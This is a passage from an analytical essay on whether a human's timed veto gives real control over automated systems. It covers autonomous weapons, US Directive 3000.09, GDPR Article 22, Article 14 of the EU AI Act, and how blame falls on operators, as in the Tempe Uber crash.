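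His second reason is that the system attacks if the operator does nothing. The law of war requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. At the veto level, an operator who is still unsure when the time runs out has in effect allowed an attack on someone this rule is meant to protect.

The legal argument is stronger than the psychological one. The psychological argument also applies to approval, which is why Sharkey rejects level 3 too, and his evidence for it is indirect. He cites an experiment by Cummings in which people supervising missiles became less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong, but they were approving recommendations, not vetoing them. His example of a rushed veto is the Patriot shootdowns, although according to the official accounts of the Tornado shootdown, the Patriot crew decided to fire. The legal argument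 doesn't rely on this evidence, but it applies only when the target is a person or a place where people might be, because the duty to give the benefit of the doubt doesn't cover incoming rockets.

### Vetoes too short to use

Some critics count a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor has no realistic chance to intervene. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, told the UN Human Rights Council that a supervisor may in practice be out of the loop because robots often decide in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind those decisions.

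The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a computer's decision speed does not set the length of the veto window. A computer that selects a target in a microsecond can still wait a minute before firing. The target usually shortens the window, since it may move, hide or hit something. Lack of information is a harder problem to solve, as in the Tornado shootdown, where the crew had about a minute to decide but knew too little.

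Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, similarly calls a weapon "fully autonomous" if its human supervision is too limited to make a difference. It cites Peter Singer, who writes about military robots, on the C-RAM, a gun the United States used in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Singer says the operator has half a second to override the gun, and few operators are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgement. If a trained operator's median response time were 2 seconds, with the spread used in the earlier examples, fewer than three vetoes in 1,000 would come within half a second.

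The evidence on what operators of such weapons do is unclear. Human Rights Watch also quotes a US Army publication in which a human "certifies" the C-RAM's target, which sounds like approval rather than a veto. The group describes the operator of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, as deciding almost instantly whether to give the command to fire, which is also approval. Other writers, however, use Iron Dome as an example of the veto level. MANTIS, a German system, can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a shell about three kilometres away. Human Rights Watch could not tell from its sources whether the operator who monitors MANTIS can override it.

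### The case for the veto in defence

Requiring approval can be fatal once an attack has begun. Suppose 20 rockets approach a base at once, the defenders must engage each within 6 seconds, and an operator takes 2 seconds to check one. At the approval level, the operator approves three interceptions and the other 17 rockets keep coming. At the veto level, the system engages all 20, though the operator still has time to check only three. The unchecked interceptions are a smaller risk because a needless one usually wastes ammunition, while a missed rocket may kill everyone in a building.

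The critics largely accept this argument. Human Rights Watch considers these systems less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place and destroy munitions, though it warns that shrapnel from a successful interception can still hurt people in populated areas. In a later review of US policy, Human Rights Watch (2013) found that the Pentagon's lighter rules for supervised defensive weapons matched its own position.

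Heyns sets out several arguments that supporters of autonomy make for using it beyond defence. Robots do not kill out of panic or revenge. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired at. A robot could also keep working behind enemy lines after losing contact with its operator. Heyns accepts that a weapon which only returns fire, on a traditional battlefield, might in some cases comply with the law. But he also asks whether a machine should decide to kill anyone, including enemy fighters, and if it should not, better accuracy does not make it acceptable.

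Staffing needs are another reason to use veto-level automation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that one small attack drone in Ukraine may need three to six people, including a pilot, an operator watching the sensors and a commander who decides on the strike. Having one person supervise many drones, with a veto over each, would save much of that labour. Jamming would still be a problem, because the supervisor cannot send a veto to a drone that has lost its link.

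In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that human control should prevent unlawful harm when a weapon malfunctions, ensure that someone can be held accountable for the attack, and leave decisions about life and property to a moral agent. By default, they would require a human to choose every target, as at Sharkey's levels 1 and 2. States could agree on exceptions based on the weapon's task, where it is used and how it works, but never on full autonomy. For example, human approval would be enough for targets that humans had already picked during planning. A veto would be acceptable for defending sites and vehicles with people in them, using systems such as Iron Dome, MANTIS and Phalanx, the US Navy's anti-missile gun.

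Sharkey's veto level gives the human "restricted time to veto", while Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a supervisor who can override the weapon and abort the attack, with no mention of time. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. Someone could consistently reject a ten-second veto over an attack on a village but accept an operator's power to switch off a gun that shoots at shells.

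Amoroso and Tamburrini concede in a footnote that some defensive weapons have to respond faster than a human can, and suggest special rules and displays for them, such as colours that show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. But an operator who cannot respond in time has no more control over that shot than at their fifth level, which they reject. The kind of target and the place seem to make these weapons acceptable more than the veto does.

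The operator can still exercise control on a longer timescale. If a friendly aircraft is due to cross the area in five minutes, the operator can tell the gun to hold fire until it has passed. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack, because a weapon that circles for hours looking for targets may meet civilians who were not there when the commander launched it. An operator beside a fixed gun can respond to such changes, even without enough time to judge each shot.

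### Operator-supervised weapons in US policy

US policy treats a weapon with a human veto as autonomous. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition explicitly includes operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports. The 2012 version called them "human-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision dropped "human" before "operator", but the directive still defines an operator as a person.

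Neither version sets a veto window. The 2012 definition required that operators be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Like Sheridan and Verplank's "plenty of time", this sets the designer a result to achieve instead of a number of seconds. It also allows the operator to intervene after the weapon has started firing, so it covers some weapons that give no warning before they fire.

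The label "operator-supervised" matters because it can exempt an autonomous weapon from the approval that senior officials must normally give before development and again before use. The U.S. Department of Defense's older text exempted weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but not weapons that select humans as targets. The 2023 version added weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels from objects such as missiles. This weakens the original justification, because failing to intercept an attack on an uncrewed vehicle or vessel may destroy only a machine.

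Under the older text, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact with its operator, it also could not select a new target that no authorised person had chosen. The default without human input was therefore not to start a new attack, whereas at level 6 the default is to act.

Officials do not always describe the policy accurately. In 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, had pointed out that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves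 open how much judgment is appropriate.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. US senator Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum, according to Breaking Defense. The revision was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) noted in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people often confuse "operator-supervised" with other terms.

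CSIS argues that the new version should also cover software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. This would matter for the veto because an operator who objects to one shot may be reacting to a choice the software made for a hundred drones. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment. This test would at least distinguish a half-second override window from a ten-minute one, which the label "operator-supervised" does not.

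### Unused vetoes under European data protection law

The same question arises in civilian law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a bank's software refuses loan applications at the end of each day unless a clerk objects, the question is whether a refusal is based solely on automated processing when the clerk says nothing.

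The official guidance suggests that a decision that takes effect without a veto is still solely automated, unless the clerk really considered the case. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together Europe's data protection authorities, wrote in its 2018 guidelines that a company cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating" human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, so the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who never opened the file does not meet this standard, even if vetoing the decision would have been easy.

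A clerk who studied an application and deliberately let the refusal stand probably does meet the standard for human control. The bank's records could look the same whether or not the clerk reviewed the application, so the bank would need evidence of the review, such as a note of what the clerk considered. It would also need enough staff. If the software refuses 200 applications a day and one clerk has seven hours to check them, each application gets about two minutes.

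The structure of Article 22 supports this reading. When a company relies on the exception for contracts or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The regulation therefore treats the chance of human intervention as a safeguard for decisions that are already solely automated. If that chance alone took a decision outside the article, a company could avoid the article's rules by offering the safeguard they require.

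Courts have also treated decisions as automated despite nominal human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the employees' role had been little more than symbolic.

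In both cases, a company pointed to people who had taken some part in the decision. Neither case involved a timed veto, but a clerk who did nothing while a deadline passed has a weaker claim than they did to have taken part. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since set a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

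### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 focuses on the design of the system rather than on who made a particular decision. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can afford a loan. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

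Article 14 does not require any particular level of automation, so a system at the veto level could comply. It also sets no minimum time for a veto. But a provider would struggle to argue that people could oversee a system effectively if tests showed that most could not respond in time. The UN rule that drivers must get sufficient notice of a lane change is similar.

The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is probably the weakest of its protections, because it gives the overseer no new evidence. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so no action can be taken if either doesn't respond. The law may exempt police and border authorities from this requirement when it would be disproportionate.

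Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, no provider has to comply with Article 14 yet, whereas Article 22 has applied since 2018.

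### Blame for an action that someone had seconds to stop

It is usually fair to blame people for letting something happen only if they could have prevented it and knew, or should have known, that they ought to. A short veto window makes both conditions less likely to be met. It also makes a missed veto poor evidence that the supervisor was careless.

Suppose air traffic controllers are inattentive 5 per cent of the time and miss every warning when they are. When attentive, they always recognise a wrong climb, but their response times vary as in the earlier example, with a median of 8 seconds. With a 20-second window, about 97 per cent of attentive controllers respond in time, so there is about a 61 per cent chance that a controller who missed the veto was inattentive. With a 5-second window, only 17 per cent respond in time and that chance falls to about 6 per cent, so an investigator who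 blamed the controller would nearly always be wrong.

Organisations may blame the controller anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator with little control can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, though years of flying with automation had given them little practice at handling such a situation.

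A nominal veto can make an operator responsible in name only. Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to ensure that someone can answer for an attack, and a person with a veto button seems to meet that requirement. But a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre about military robots warned that leaving the decision to a controlling human may make that person formally responsible without being responsible in fact.

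The best reply to Elish is that people can be responsible because of earlier choices. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology, argued in 2018 that meaningful control requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. That person doesn't need to have had time to act at the last moment. For example, a driver who falls asleep may be to blame for setting out exhausted, even though he couldn't steer while asleep.

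An accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows the limits of this reply. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not classified her as a pedestrian. The software detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but it delayed braking for one second because Uber had programmed it to avoid reacting to false alarms. It alerted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

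Nobody could have acted on a warning that short. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road throughout the trip, and the board found that she had been looking at her phone. She chose to do this well before the last second, so it is reasonable to hold her partly responsible. The board also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Tracing responsibility to earlier choices therefore justifies some of the blame she received, but it also makes Uber partly responsible, as Elish's argument would suggest.

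When an operator was watching carefully but had only half a second to object, tracing leads to whoever chose the half-second and whoever switched the system on, not to the operator. In war, commanders are criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Heyns doubts that commanders will understand a robot's programming well enough for this rule to work. He suggests assigning responsibility before anyone uses the weapon, recording what it does, and reviewing the recording whenever it kills someone. For a veto system, the record should also show how long the window was, who set it, and how often operators responded in time during tests. If a commander had seen that most operators could not respond in time, it would be hard for that commander to blame the one on duty.
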